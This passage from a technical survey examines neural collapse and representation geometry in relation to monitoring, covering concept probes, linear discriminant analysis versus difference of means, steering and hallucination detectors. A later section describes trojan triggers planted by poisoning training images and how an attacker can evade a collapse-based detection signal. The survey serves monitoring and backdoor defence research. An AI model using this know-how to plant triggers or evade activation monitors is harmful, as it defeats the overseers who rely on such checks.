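The unique IDs matter more later in training. Because each one has its own vector, training can eventually place every input anywhere, as the unconstrained features model assumes. The researchers proved that the best arrangement is then a simplex, although they had to assume that gradient descent reaches it. Their proof also requires the rescaling to unit length. They report that without this rescaling, the semantic structure remains even at the end of training, so a seemingly minor design choice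 can determine whether the relations between labels survive.

Training with several labels per input could also preserve these relations. Suppose the labels were the six attributes, and each input had two correct labels, such as "red" and "circle". The theory of shared continuations from *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* then gives an exact solution. The table compares this solution with the two stages of training on single labels, using the cosine between a red circle and three other inputs.

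| Other input | Change in first step, one label each | Full collapse, one label each | Optimum, two labels each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 0.40 | −0.14 | 0.20 |
| Blue circle | −0.10 | −0.14 | 0.43 |
| Blue square | −0.70 | −0.14 | −0.37 |

When each input has two labels, inputs that share an attribute stay closer together even at the optimum. But this preserves only labelled attributes, so the difference between "dark red" and "light red" would still disappear if both were labelled "red". These are also theoretical predictions about the optimum, which a trained network might not reach.

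It is unclear how far the experiments apply to real language models. The researchers trained the small transformers on the same inputs up to 10,000 times, whereas developers usually train a language model on each text only a few times. The small transformers also made only one prediction per sequence. A real language model predicts every word, including those near the start of a text, where short contexts repeat with different continuations. The researchers don't know whether these early predictions help to build semantic structure or make up too small a share of training to matter. Developers may also stop training real models before they leave the semantic phase.

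### Hidden groups within a class

The small differences that remain after a class appears to have collapsed can contain useful information. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) showed this in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* by merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as "airplane or dog" and "cat or ship", and training a ResNet-18 to predict only the pair. The network's representations collapsed into five classes by the standard measures of within-class spread and equal spacing.

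The researchers then split each pair into two groups by compressing the activations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for visualising clusters, and applying a standard clustering algorithm. They used these groups as labels to train a linear classifier on the original activations. The classifier identified the ten original classes with more than 93 per cent accuracy on test images, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The procedure required the number of groups in advance, and the researchers matched the groups to class names in whichever way gave the highest accuracy.

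The hidden groups were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data. This result and the later finding that semantic structure is temporary do not necessarily conflict, because the two studies measured different things. The artificial-language experiments measured whether different labels remained related, while the merged-class experiments measured whether inputs with the same label remained distinguishable. The artificial-language models also trained for ten times as many passes on much smaller datasets.

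Yang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, which bears more directly on relations between labels. They randomly split each CIFAR-10 class into two, so that half the cats had one label and half had another. The activations first formed ten groups and later began to separate into 20. At the end of training, the two halves of each original class were still closer to each other than to other classes, though less so than earlier in training.

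What survives depends on how different the hidden groups are. CIFAR-100 comes with 20 official categories of five related classes each. In a ResNet-18 trained on these categories, bicycles and motorcycles overlapped within the vehicle category but were separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters also overlapped. With randomly combined classes, the hidden groups separated much better. Subtle distinctions within a category would therefore be the hardest for an overseer to detect.

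The hidden groups appeared in ResNet and DenseNet models but not in VGG models. Some learning rates and weight-decay settings made the groups clearer than others did.

A linear probe can read small differences by using larger weights. If the distances within a class shrink to a thousandth of their former size, a probe with weights a thousand times as large can make the same distinctions, unless numerical rounding has erased them. But the network's own classifier doesn't have such large weights, so these differences hardly affect its output, and a probe that reads them doesn't achieve faithful recovery.

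### Collapse and transfer to new tasks

Transfer learning is a more practical test of what collapse discards. A researcher trains a network on one set of classes, freezes it, and fits a linear classifier on its activations to distinguish the classes in another dataset. This is much like fitting a probe for a concept that the training labels did not include.

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, compared nine training objectives on ImageNet. They trained eight ResNet-50 models with each objective and measured how strongly the last-layer activations separated the classes:

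$$R^2=1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}.$$

Here $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance between activations from the same class, and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all activations. Full collapse would give an $R^2$ of 1. The table shows four of the objectives, with the accuracy of linear classifiers on three other datasets.

| Objective | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation ($R^2$) | Food | Cars | Pets |
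|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 74.6% | 60.3% | 92.0% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 72.7% | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 62.0% | 36.7% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 39.8% | 15.3% | 84.7% |

Across all nine objectives, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93. The objectives also differed in other ways, so Kornblith and colleagues varied a single setting, the temperature of the cosine softmax objective. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6 per cent but increased class separation from 0.634 to 0.770. Accuracy at identifying car models fell from 38.6 to 25.7 per cent. A network can therefore lose a lot of information about other distinctions while performing equally well on the original task.

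Information was lost mostly in the last layers. Kornblith and colleagues compared activations across networks and found consistent differences between training objectives only in roughly the last third of each network. The objective also mattered much less when they retrained all the layers on the new task. Average accuracy was 86.2 per cent for networks first trained with ordinary cross-entropy and 85.6 per cent for those first trained with squared error. An overseer who can probe earlier layers may avoid much of this loss.

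Greater separation did help when the new task used the old classes. A new linear classifier for the ImageNet classes, fitted on 40,000 images, did better on networks with more separation. This probably explains why transfer to the pets dataset declined so little, since 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. Collapse makes the training labels easier to read but other properties harder to read.

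In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) found a similar trade-off between parts of the same network. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes with a method that makes a late part of the network collapse more than an earlier part, then tested both parts on eight other datasets. Transfer error is the share of images from new classes that a fitted classifier gets wrong. Detection error is the share of unfamiliar images that the network accepts as familiar when it accepts 95 per cent of the familiar ones.

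| Network and part | Spread within classes (NC1) | Transfer error | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, earlier | 2.175 | 41.85% | 87.62% |
| VGG17, later | 0.393 | 66.36% | 65.10% |
| ResNet18, earlier | 1.762 | 47.72% | 86.17% |
| ResNet18, later | 0.341 | 63.08% | 69.70% |
| ViT-T, earlier | 5.769 | 52.63% | 90.89% |
| ViT-T, later | 2.748 | 63.53% | 83.16% |

In all three networks, the more collapsed part was better at detecting unfamiliar images but worse at distinguishing the classes they belonged to. An overseer might therefore use a collapsed layer to notice that an input is unusual, then examine an earlier layer to find out why. However, the lowest detection error was 65 per cent, so the networks accepted most unfamiliar images.

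The two parts also differ in depth and in how Harun and colleagues trained them, so collapse may not explain the whole difference. The temperature experiment is better evidence that collapse itself hurts transfer, because it compares the same layer in otherwise identical networks.

### Symmetry that comes from the data

A symmetric arrangement can also preserve relations between concepts. The simplex does not encode them because one-hot labels make all classes interchangeable. Other symmetries come from patterns in the data. For example, moving every month forward by one changes each name but keeps the intervals between months the same.

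Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, used this kind of symmetry to explain why language models represent the months as a circle. They started with word-embedding models, which learn a vector for each word from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability of finding words i and j together, and let $P_i$ and $P_j$ be their individual frequencies. These models approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of the matrix

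$$M_{ij}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j},$$

which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. For the months, this quantity depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so January is related to March in the same way as June is to August.

The four seasons provide a smaller example. Suppose M has an entry of 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones:

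$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.4&0.1&0.4\\0.4&1&0.4&0.1\\0.1&0.4&1&0.4\\0.4&0.1&0.4&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has eigenvalues 1.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The eigenvector for 1.9 has the same value for every season, so subtracting the average removes it. The two eigenvectors for 0.9 place the seasons at the corners of a square, with winter opposite summer and spring opposite autumn. The last eigenvector moves one opposite pair up and the other down by a smaller amount. If all the off-diagonal entries were 0.4, the last three eigenvalues would be equal and the seasons would form a regular tetrahedron, which is a simplex. The seasons therefore form a simplex when the data contain no information about which are closer together.

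Karkada and colleagues proved that the word vectors for any number of evenly spaced points on a cycle have cosines and sines as their coordinates. The slowest-varying pair forms a circle, and faster-varying pairs add ripples. For sequences that do not wrap around, such as years, the theory predicts an open curve with ripples. These predictions closely matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models. The proofs cover only the word-embedding models, so for large language models the theory is supported only by this match.

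The circle also persisted in word-embedding models of moderate dimension after the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two different months. They explain this with a model in which many other words also vary with the time of year, so the months' relations to those words are enough to recover the cycle.

An inspector can estimate the interval between two months from the angle between them on the circle, which would be impossible with a simplex. But no single concept direction captures the whole cycle. April and October, for instance, fall at the same point along the line from January to July.

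### Whether language models store categories as simplices

Some research appears to show that language models use simplices for categories. This would be surprising if it meant the same thing as neural collapse, because *Linguistic Collapse* found no sign that the angles between next-word classes become more equal. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied the output weight vectors that Gemma-2B, a model with two billion parameters, uses to score each token. They represented a category such as "mammal" by a vector chosen so that its inner product is roughly the same for all words in the category and near zero for other words.

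The vectors for k mutually exclusive categories provably form a simplex if the model can assign the categories any combination of probabilities. Suppose the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line. Moving along that line could not raise the probability of fish without changing the ratio between mammal and bird. The three vectors must therefore form a triangle, which is the simplex for three categories.

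The theorem establishes a weaker property than neural collapse. In geometry, a simplex is any set of k points that needs k − 1 dimensions, so every triangle is a simplex whatever the lengths of its sides. Neural collapse requires a regular simplex, in which every pair of points is the same distance apart. The theorem would allow cars and trucks to be very close together and both far from dogs.

Park and colleagues also transform the weight vectors before measuring angles. If γ(y) is the weight vector of token y, the transformed vector is

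$$g(y)=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\left(\gamma(y)-\mathbb E[\gamma]\right).$$

This operation, called whitening, subtracts the average and rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. It tends to make different vectors closer to perpendicular.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the simplices and right angles are unsurprising. Random vectors are nearly perpendicular in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, and a few of them almost always span enough dimensions to form a simplex. The paper reports that the original code also finds simplices in five nonsense categories, each containing about 100 unrelated things, and when the model's weight vectors are replaced with random ones.

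The critique gives an example with six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. Whitening can make their vectors perpendicular, with length 1. The example labels a, b and c "bleggs", and a alone a "lant". With Park and colleagues' scaling, the "blegg" vector is the average of the vectors for a, b and c. Its squared length and its inner product with the "lant" vector are both 1/3, so the difference between the two vectors is perpendicular to the "blegg" vector. Park and colleagues predict this same relationship for real hierarchies such as animals and mammals, but it holds here even though the categories are meaningless.

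One of the original researchers replied to an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. The researcher pointed out that a plot meant to show joy and sadness as perpendicular was made without estimating a vector for joy. When both vectors were estimated, their cosine was 0.22. The researcher also accepted that the original experiments had too few controls, and the team added new ones.

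These controls support part of the original claim. Park and colleagues used 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They estimated each category's vector from 70 per cent of its words and tested it on the rest. On a scale where full membership is 1, the remaining words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the weight vectors among the tokens, the remaining words also scored close to 0. The trained weights therefore contain information about these categories that random weights do not.

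Shuffling alone is not enough to test the result for hierarchies, because shuffled vectors still gave right angles when the words for "mammal" were a subset of those for "animal", as the "blegg" example would suggest. The researchers then drew a separate 70 per cent sample for each category, so that the overlap was no longer complete. The real vectors still had cosines near zero, but the shuffled ones moved to about −0.2. Real hierarchies therefore affect the geometry, although right angles alone don't prove it. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes this kind of structure to word co-occurrence, the same source as the circle of months.

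The controls provide much weaker evidence for the simplex. In the reply, the researcher described the main contribution as giving category vectors a length, from which the simplices follow naturally. A reader who repeated the test with random tokens also found simplices, though the points were closer to the centre than those for animals. Finding a simplex therefore does not distinguish real categories from random ones, though its size might.

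The WordNet results are also evidence against a regular simplex covering all categories. The vectors for "bird" and "mammal" both contain the vector for "animal", so their cosine is well above zero, while the vectors for unrelated categories are nearly perpendicular. These angles preserve relations between categories that full collapse would remove. However, the results cover only the output weights, and this whitening method does not work for the internal layers that overseers would most like to read.

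## Reading a single concept direction for monitoring

An overseer who wants to monitor one known concept, such as whether a request is harmful, can use labelled examples to find a direction in activation space and set a threshold along it. Neural collapse helps because, under the right conditions, several standard ways of finding the direction give the same answer. But the same symmetry also lets a probe detect a group of classes even when the grouping plays no role in the model's computation.

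### When simple estimators agree

Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the mean activations on examples with and without the concept, and let $\Delta=\mu_+-\mu_-$. Activations in each group vary around their mean, and we call this variation noise. For simplicity, we assume that its covariance, $\Sigma_W$, is the same for both groups.

An overseer could use Δ, the difference between the two groups' means, as the concept direction. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) instead uses $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta$, the direction along which the groups are farthest apart relative to their spread. If the groups are also two of the network's training classes, the overseer could also use the difference between the classifier's weight vectors for those classes, $w_+-w_-$.

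If the noise is equally strong in every direction, then $\Sigma_W=\sigma^2 I$ and LDA gives $\Delta/\sigma^2$, which has the same direction as Δ. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also notes that the two directions agree in this case. Under self-duality (NC3), $w_+-w_-$ is also a multiple of Δ, so all three methods give the same direction.

Shrinking all the noise by the same factor makes the LDA vector $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta$ longer but does not turn it, so variability collapse (NC1) could be almost complete while LDA still gives a very different direction from the other methods. People usually add a small constant γ to the variance in every direction and compute $(\Sigma_W+\gamma I)^{-1}\Delta$ instead. Once the noise is much smaller than γ, this is close to $\Delta/\gamma$, and LDA again gives nearly the same direction as the others.

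How far apart can the directions be? If κ is the ratio of the largest noise variance to the smallest, the cosine between Δ and $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta$ is at least

$$\frac{2\sqrt{\kappa}}{\kappa+1}.$$

This is 0.8 for κ = 4 and 0.2 for κ = 100. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) also concludes that the two directions are strongly correlated unless the noise is extremely uneven, and that adding γ brings them closer.

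### What uneven noise changes

Suppose activations have two coordinates, and a concept such as "the subject is plural" moves only the first, so that Δ = (2, 0). Sentence length moves both coordinates together, which gives them noise of variance 1 each and a correlation of 0.9. LDA then gives the direction (1, −0.9), which is 42 degrees away from Δ. This direction subtracts 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first because the second coordinate shows how much of the first is due to length.

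With normally distributed noise and a threshold halfway between the means, a probe along Δ misclassifies 16 per cent of examples, while the LDA probe misclassifies 1.1 per cent. LDA is better for a monitor that only has to detect the concept.

LDA finds the direction from which a concept is easiest to read, which can differ from the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, call the first the filter and the second the pattern, terms borrowed from neuroimaging. A linear probe estimates the filter, and the difference of means estimates the pattern. The two directions coincide in general only if the noise is equal in all directions.

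The difference matters when removing a concept. If we delete the filter direction (1, −0.9) from the activations in the example, a new linear probe still does better than chance, with an error rate of 31 per cent. Deleting Δ instead makes the two means coincide, and no linear probe can then get its error rate below 50 per cent.

### How many labelled examples it takes

Even when the noise is uniform, the overseer has to estimate Δ from a limited number of examples. With n examples on each side and noise of standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions, the estimate contains random error with an average squared length of $2d\sigma^2/n$. If the means are S standard deviations apart, the cosine between the estimated direction and the true one is roughly

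$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+2d/(nS^2)}}.$$

The table uses d = 4,096, a typical width for a language model with about 8 billion parameters. It gives the angle between the estimated and true directions, with the probe's error rate on new examples in brackets.

| Distance between means | 10 examples per side | 100 per side | 1,000 per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 86° (47%) | 78° (41%) | 55° (28%) |
| 10σ | 71° (5%) | 42° (0.01%) | 16° (below 0.01%) |
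| 50σ | 30° (below 0.01%) | 10° (below 0.01%) | 3° (below 0.01%) |

Increasing the separation S helps more than adding labels, because S is squared in the formula. This is the strongest argument that collapse helps monitoring. If training makes the classes five times as compact, the overseer needs only a twenty-fifth as many labels to estimate the direction equally accurately.

The table also shows that a probe can predict well with the wrong direction. With means 10σ apart and ten examples per side, the probe is right 95 per cent of the time even though its direction is 71 degrees off. The means are so far apart that even a small component along Δ separates the groups. An overseer therefore can't tell from a probe's accuracy alone whether it has found the direction the model uses.

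Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, developed a theory of this kind of learning in biological and artificial networks, including cases where the noise is uneven. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* gives their formula for the error of a classifier that learns from m examples. The error falls as the centres of the two concepts move apart relative to the spread within each concept. It also falls when the same total noise occupies more dimensions, because less of it then lies along any one direction. More examples reduce every noise term except the variation within a concept along the line between the two centres. Because of that term, a probe along Δ in the plural example still gets 16 per cent wrong with unlimited labels.

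### Every grouping of classes looks like a concept

Many concepts that overseers care about are broader than a single class. Suppose a probe for "animal" works perfectly on a network that classifies the ten CIFAR-10 categories, six of which are animals. If the network is collapsed, a probe for any other six classes would work just as well, so the probe's success does not show that the network represents animals as a group.

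Let $u_1,\dots,u_C$ be the unit vectors of a simplex, and let $g$ be the sum of any s of them. The squared length of g contains s terms equal to 1 and $s(s-1)$ terms equal to $-1/(C-1)$, so

$$\|g\|^2 = s-\frac{s(s-1)}{C-1}=\frac{s(C-s)}{C-1}.$$

This depends on how many classes are in the group but not on which ones. The inner product of g with a class vector is

$$\langle g,u_j\rangle=\begin{cases}\dfrac{C-s}{C-1} & \text{if } j \text{ is in the group,}\\[2mm] -\dfrac{s}{C-1} & \text{if it is not.}\end{cases}$$

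The first value is always positive and the second always negative. A linear probe along g therefore separates any group of classes from all the others. The gap between the two values, measured along a direction of unit length, is

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{s(C-s)(C-1)}}.$$

For the six CIFAR-10 animals, the gap is 0.68 times the length of a class vector. It is the same for all 210 ways to choose six of the ten classes. A probe for "bird, cat, truck, ship, frog or deer" would be exactly as accurate as the probe for "animal" and would need the same number of labels.

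Large groups are harder to read in networks with many classes. If a network has 1,000 classes and a group contains half of them, the gap is only 0.063. To keep errors near 2 per cent, the standard deviation of the noise along the probe's direction would have to be at most about 1.6 per cent of a class vector's length. Poor accuracy for a broad concept in such a network could therefore be due simply to classes that are not compact enough.

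A flat boundary can split any C points that span C − 1 dimensions into any two groups, even if the angles between the points are unequal. High-dimensional spaces usually have enough dimensions for this, as they do for the simplices of random categories in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. If the angles are equal, all groupings of the same size are also equally easy to read.

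A better test is to train the "animal" probe on five of the animals and three of the vehicles, then apply it to the two left-out classes, horse and truck. Under full collapse, a left-out class has the same inner product with every class used in training. If the probe is the average of the five animal vectors minus the average of the three vehicle vectors, the training animals score 0.22, the training vehicles score −0.37, and horse and truck both score exactly 0, so the probe does not separate them. If horse scored higher than truck, that would be evidence that the network places horses nearer to other animals.

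Neuroscientists use a similar test, cross-condition generalisation. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* explains it with triangles and circles that are either red or blue. A decoder learns to tell the shapes apart using only red examples and is then tested on blue ones. If the representations of the four stimuli form a square, with shape along one side and colour along the other, the decoder works on the blue examples without retraining. If they form a tetrahedron, which is a four-point simplex, the decoder cannot tell the blue shapes apart because both get the same score.

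The square's corresponding weakness is that no linear probe can separate red triangles and blue circles from the other two stimuli, whereas in a tetrahedron one can. According to *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex* (Bernardi et al., 2020), representations that pass this test typically have only as many dimensions as they have variables. This low-dimensional arrangement would be more informative to an overseer than a simplex, because a probe can fail for meaningless groups.

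### Concept probes in language models

Language models do not collapse fully, so their activations may contain real groupings, and the noise may be large and uneven. The choice of estimator can then matter a great deal. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) compared how well several estimators detect hallucinations, harmful requests, toxic messages and untruthful statements.

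Their method uses the average gradient outer product, discussed earlier as a possible cause of collapse. For each layer, they fit a non-linear predictor of the concept from the last token's activation. They then compute the matrix M from the predictor's gradients, use M to change how the predictor measures distances between activations, and fit it again. After a few rounds, they take the leading eigenvectors of M as the concept directions. Because the gradients come from the predictor rather than the language model, these directions help predict the concept, but the language model may not use them.

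They also combined layers by projecting each layer's activation onto that layer's concept directions and training a final predictor on all the projections. The table gives some of their results. Those for HaluEval (hallucinations) are from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and those for the other tasks are from Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. The F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that the probe flags, and a perfect score is 1. LAT is an earlier method based on principal components.

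| Method | HaluEval (accuracy) | AgentHarm (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) | TruthGen (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based, best layer | 91.6% | 0.850 | 0.686 | 0.909 |
| Linear regression, best layer | 92.0% | 0.669 | 0.734 | 0.907 |
| Logistic regression, best layer | 92.8% | 0.731 | 0.683 | 0.907 |
| LAT, best layer | 77.3% | 0.595 | 0.324 | 0.884 |
| Gradient-based, all layers | 93.8% | 0.833 | 0.751 | 0.898 |
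| Linear regression, all layers | 92.9% | 0.825 | 0.754 | 0.906 |
| Asking the model itself | 60.0% | 0.426 | 0.588 | 0.892 |

On three of the four tasks, the best probes did much better than the same model did when asked directly. They also beat GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which scored 65.2 per cent on HaluEval and 0.127 on AgentHarm. Newer models might do better than GPT-4o.

The advantage of the gradient-based method is less consistent. On AgentHarm, it performed far better than the simpler probes when each used a single layer, but linear regression did nearly as well when it used all the layers. On TruthGen, the estimators hardly differed in performance.

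The gradient-based method also did well when the researchers took directions learned from hallucinated answers to questions and used them to detect hallucinations in general. Its single-layer F1 score was 0.669, compared with 0.617 for linear regression and 0.244 for logistic regression. With collapsed classes and uniform noise, all these estimators would have found nearly the same direction. The differences suggest that these two conditions did not both hold, although limited training data could also cause some of them.

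These benchmarks label the text that the model reads. In TruthGen, for example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote many of the true and false statements. A probe that recognises false statements by another model might not detect when the monitored model is itself lying, which is what an overseer usually wants to know.

### Unfamiliar inputs and implanted triggers

Collapse also suggests a way to monitor a network without concept labels. In a collapsed layer, the activation for a familiar input lies close to one of the C class means. An overseer could therefore flag any activation that is far from every class mean, or that has much of its length outside the C − 1 dimensions the means span. The network may still map an unfamiliar image close to a class mean, because its earlier layers have learned to discard everything except evidence for the known classes. In experiments by Harun and colleagues, the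 more collapsed parts of networks were better at detecting unfamiliar images but still missed most of them.

Similar statistics might reveal that someone has tampered with a network. In a trojan attack, an attacker adds a trigger, such as a small yellow patch, to some training images and gives them all the same target label. The trained network works normally unless an image contains the trigger, in which case it outputs the target class. Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, reasoned that singling out one class in this way should disturb the symmetry. They trained networks on clean and poisoned versions of three image datasets. The table shows three of their measures for a dataset of traffic signs and for CIFAR-100, along with the share of training images they poisoned.

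| Measure | Signs, clean | Signs, 5% | Signs, 20% | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 1% | CIFAR-100, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread within classes (NC1) | 0.157 | 1.348 | 5.062 | 0.892 | 0.917 | 0.883 |
| Variation in length of weight vectors (NC2) | 0.180 | 0.217 | 0.280 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.053 |
| Disagreement with nearest-mean rule (NC4) | 0% | 1.7% | 16.8% | 0% | 0% | 0.01% |

On traffic signs, all three measures got much worse with poisoning. On CIFAR-100, the spread within classes hardly changed and was slightly lower with 5 per cent poisoning than with none. On CIFAR-10, Gu and colleagues found no significant difference in NC1 or NC4. So not all of their results support their statement that clean networks collapse at least as much as poisoned ones on every measure.

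The lengths of the weight vectors are the most promising signal, since they became more uneven with poisoning in all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the target class had a shorter vector than the others. The images that poisoning adds to the target class do not explain this, since the theory of unequal classes predicts longer weight vectors for larger classes. An inspector can measure these lengths without any data. The within-class measure is less practical because Gu and colleagues define it to include the poisoned images.

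But they did not build a detector. The clean traffic-sign network had more uneven weight vectors than any of the poisoned CIFAR-100 networks, so no single threshold would work for both. An inspector who has only the suspect network would have nothing to compare it with.

An attacker who knows about the method can also avoid leaving this signal. Gu and colleagues fixed the last layer's weights as a perfect simplex and then trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. The trigger still worked 91 per cent of the time, even though the weight vectors had equal lengths and angles.

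Their main proposal was to remove triggers without first detecting them. They replace the last layer with a random simplex, freeze it, and retrain the other layers on a small set of clean images. On a ResNet-18 with a patch trigger, this reduced the attack's success rate from 95 to 2.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for ordinary retraining on the same images and 1 per cent for Neural Cleanse, another cleansing method. Against a second kind of attack on a vision transformer, the simplex method reduced the success rate from 100 to 11 per cent, while ordinary retraining had no effect.

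### Same function, different geometry

The arrangement of a network's activations need not reflect what the network computes, although the argument for reading geometry has so far assumed that it does. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. They studied networks with one hidden layer and asked how much the inner products between activations can change while the network's output stays the same for every input.

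Suppose a hidden layer has two ReLU neurons that output (2, 1) for input A and (1, 2) for input B, so the cosine between the two activations is 0.8. If we multiply the first neuron's incoming weights and constant by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function, but the activations become (20, 1) and (10, 2) and their cosine rises to 0.99. If we instead add a third neuron that outputs 5 for A and 0 for B, and set its outgoing weights to zero, the function also stays the same, but the cosine falls to 0.33.

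Theiss and colleagues proved that a broad class of such changes always consists of adding, duplicating or rescaling neurons. Larger networks allow more of these changes. The researchers constructed networks that computed the same function but had nearly uncorrelated tables of inner products, and others that computed different functions but had highly correlated tables. By adding neurons that did not affect the output, they could make one network's geometry resemble that of a network computing a different function.

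The example also shows why a probe's success is weak evidence of what a network uses. A probe on the third neuron would distinguish A from B perfectly, yet the output does not depend on that neuron.

However, training is more likely to produce some of these networks than others. A penalty on squared weights discourages the extra neuron, because its incoming weights add to the penalty without lowering the loss. The penalty also favours neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights are equally large. Theiss and colleagues found conditions under which the network with the smallest total squared weights has a unique geometry, with features weighted by how much they contribute to the output.

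The simplex results rely on a similar penalty, so geometry and function may correspond closely in a small classifier fully trained with weight decay. There is less reason to expect this in a large language model, which has many spare neurons and usually stops training well before its weights reach such a minimum. Theiss and colleagues' proofs do not cover networks as deep as large language models.

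### What interventions add

To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers change the activation and see whether the output changes. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applications. The model may represent an applicant's gender without basing its decision on it, and a probe would detect gender whether or not the decision depended on it.

An intervention on a concept has to move the activation h along the pattern rather than the filter, because the pattern is the direction h moves when the concept changes. Suppose the rest of the model computes the score $\langle w,h\rangle$. Moving h by v then changes the score by $\langle w,v\rangle$. In the plural example, the pattern is (1, 0) and LDA's filter is (1, −0.9). A model with w = (0, 1) doesn't use the concept, but moving along the filter changes its score by −0.9, which wrongly suggests that the model does.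 A model with w = (0.9, 1) uses the concept, but moving along the filter leaves its score unchanged. With uniform noise, the filter and pattern are the same, so neither mistake can happen.

Researchers often intervene on language models by steering them, which means adding a multiple of a concept direction to the activations as the model writes. When Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and their colleagues steered models to translate Python programs into JavaScript, directions from regression worked better than the difference of means, although Fel and colleagues' reasoning implies that the difference of means should be a good choice. Beaglehole and colleagues consider it an open question why directions that detect a concept should also steer models towards it.

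Successful steering does not prove that a direction represents the concept either. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) steered four models on 11 tasks, such as writing C++ or answering in overly complex words. They compared directions from probes with directions that fine-tuning had learned from ten example answers. Both kinds steered effectively, but the probe directions also detected the concepts well, while the fine-tuned directions were only slightly better at this than random directions. On several tasks, even a random direction could steer the model if the steering strength varied with the context, although this generally worked less well.

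Failed steering is just as hard to interpret. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested 512 concepts, including fears, moods and areas of expertise, on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Steering succeeded for 49 per cent of the concepts when they took the directions from the same token at every layer, as earlier work had done. It succeeded for 78 per cent when they chose the token at each layer by its attention to the words that evoked the concept. For fears, the success rate ranged from 9 to 75 per cent among four fixed tokens, all formatting tokens just before the model's reply. Someone who tried only the worst token might have concluded that the model has no direction for most fears.

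A different kind of intervention keeps part of an activation and discards the rest. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) tested it on seven language models, at eight points in training and six layers of each. They used four standard methods to break activations down into candidate directions, about half as many as the layer had dimensions. They then learned which directions to keep, penalizing larger selections, and put the reduced activations back into the model.

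They selected what to keep in three ways, each with a different goal. The first aimed to rebuild the activations. The second preserved what a linear map into the model's output layer, similar to a probe, could read from them. The third preserved the predictions that the model's own remaining layers made. The table gives medians across the models.

| What the selection preserves | Directions kept | Activation variance lost | Drop in accuracy |
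|---|---|---|---|
| The activations | 73.0% | 21.5% | 0.37 points |
| What a linear map can read | 83.4% | 27.0% | 0.47 points |
| The model's own predictions | 6.6% | 95.9% | 0.80 points |

The models' predictions hardly changed when the replacement activations missed almost 96 per cent of the original variance. Bernas and colleagues explain this with an approximation in which the change in predictions is proportional to the size of the error times the model's sensitivity in that direction. Even large errors barely change the predictions if they lie in directions to which the later layers barely respond. Much of what a probe can read from a layer may therefore have little effect on the model's predictions.

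These percentages depend on the strength of the penalty, which Bernas and colleagues did not vary. They also show only that the selected directions are sufficient. The discarded directions could contain a second copy of the same information, or matter for predictions that the tests did not include.

The paper's title is a question about when in training this happens, but the pattern across checkpoints and layers differed from model to model. Directions from earlier checkpoints described the finished model less well. When the researchers rebuilt its activations with these directions, keeping 29 per cent of them, accuracy fell by 2.7 points. A monitor built partway through training might therefore need refitting at the end. The selected directions also have no labels, and Bernas and colleagues note that some may not correspond to anything people have a name for.

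## Recovering many concepts at once from one activation

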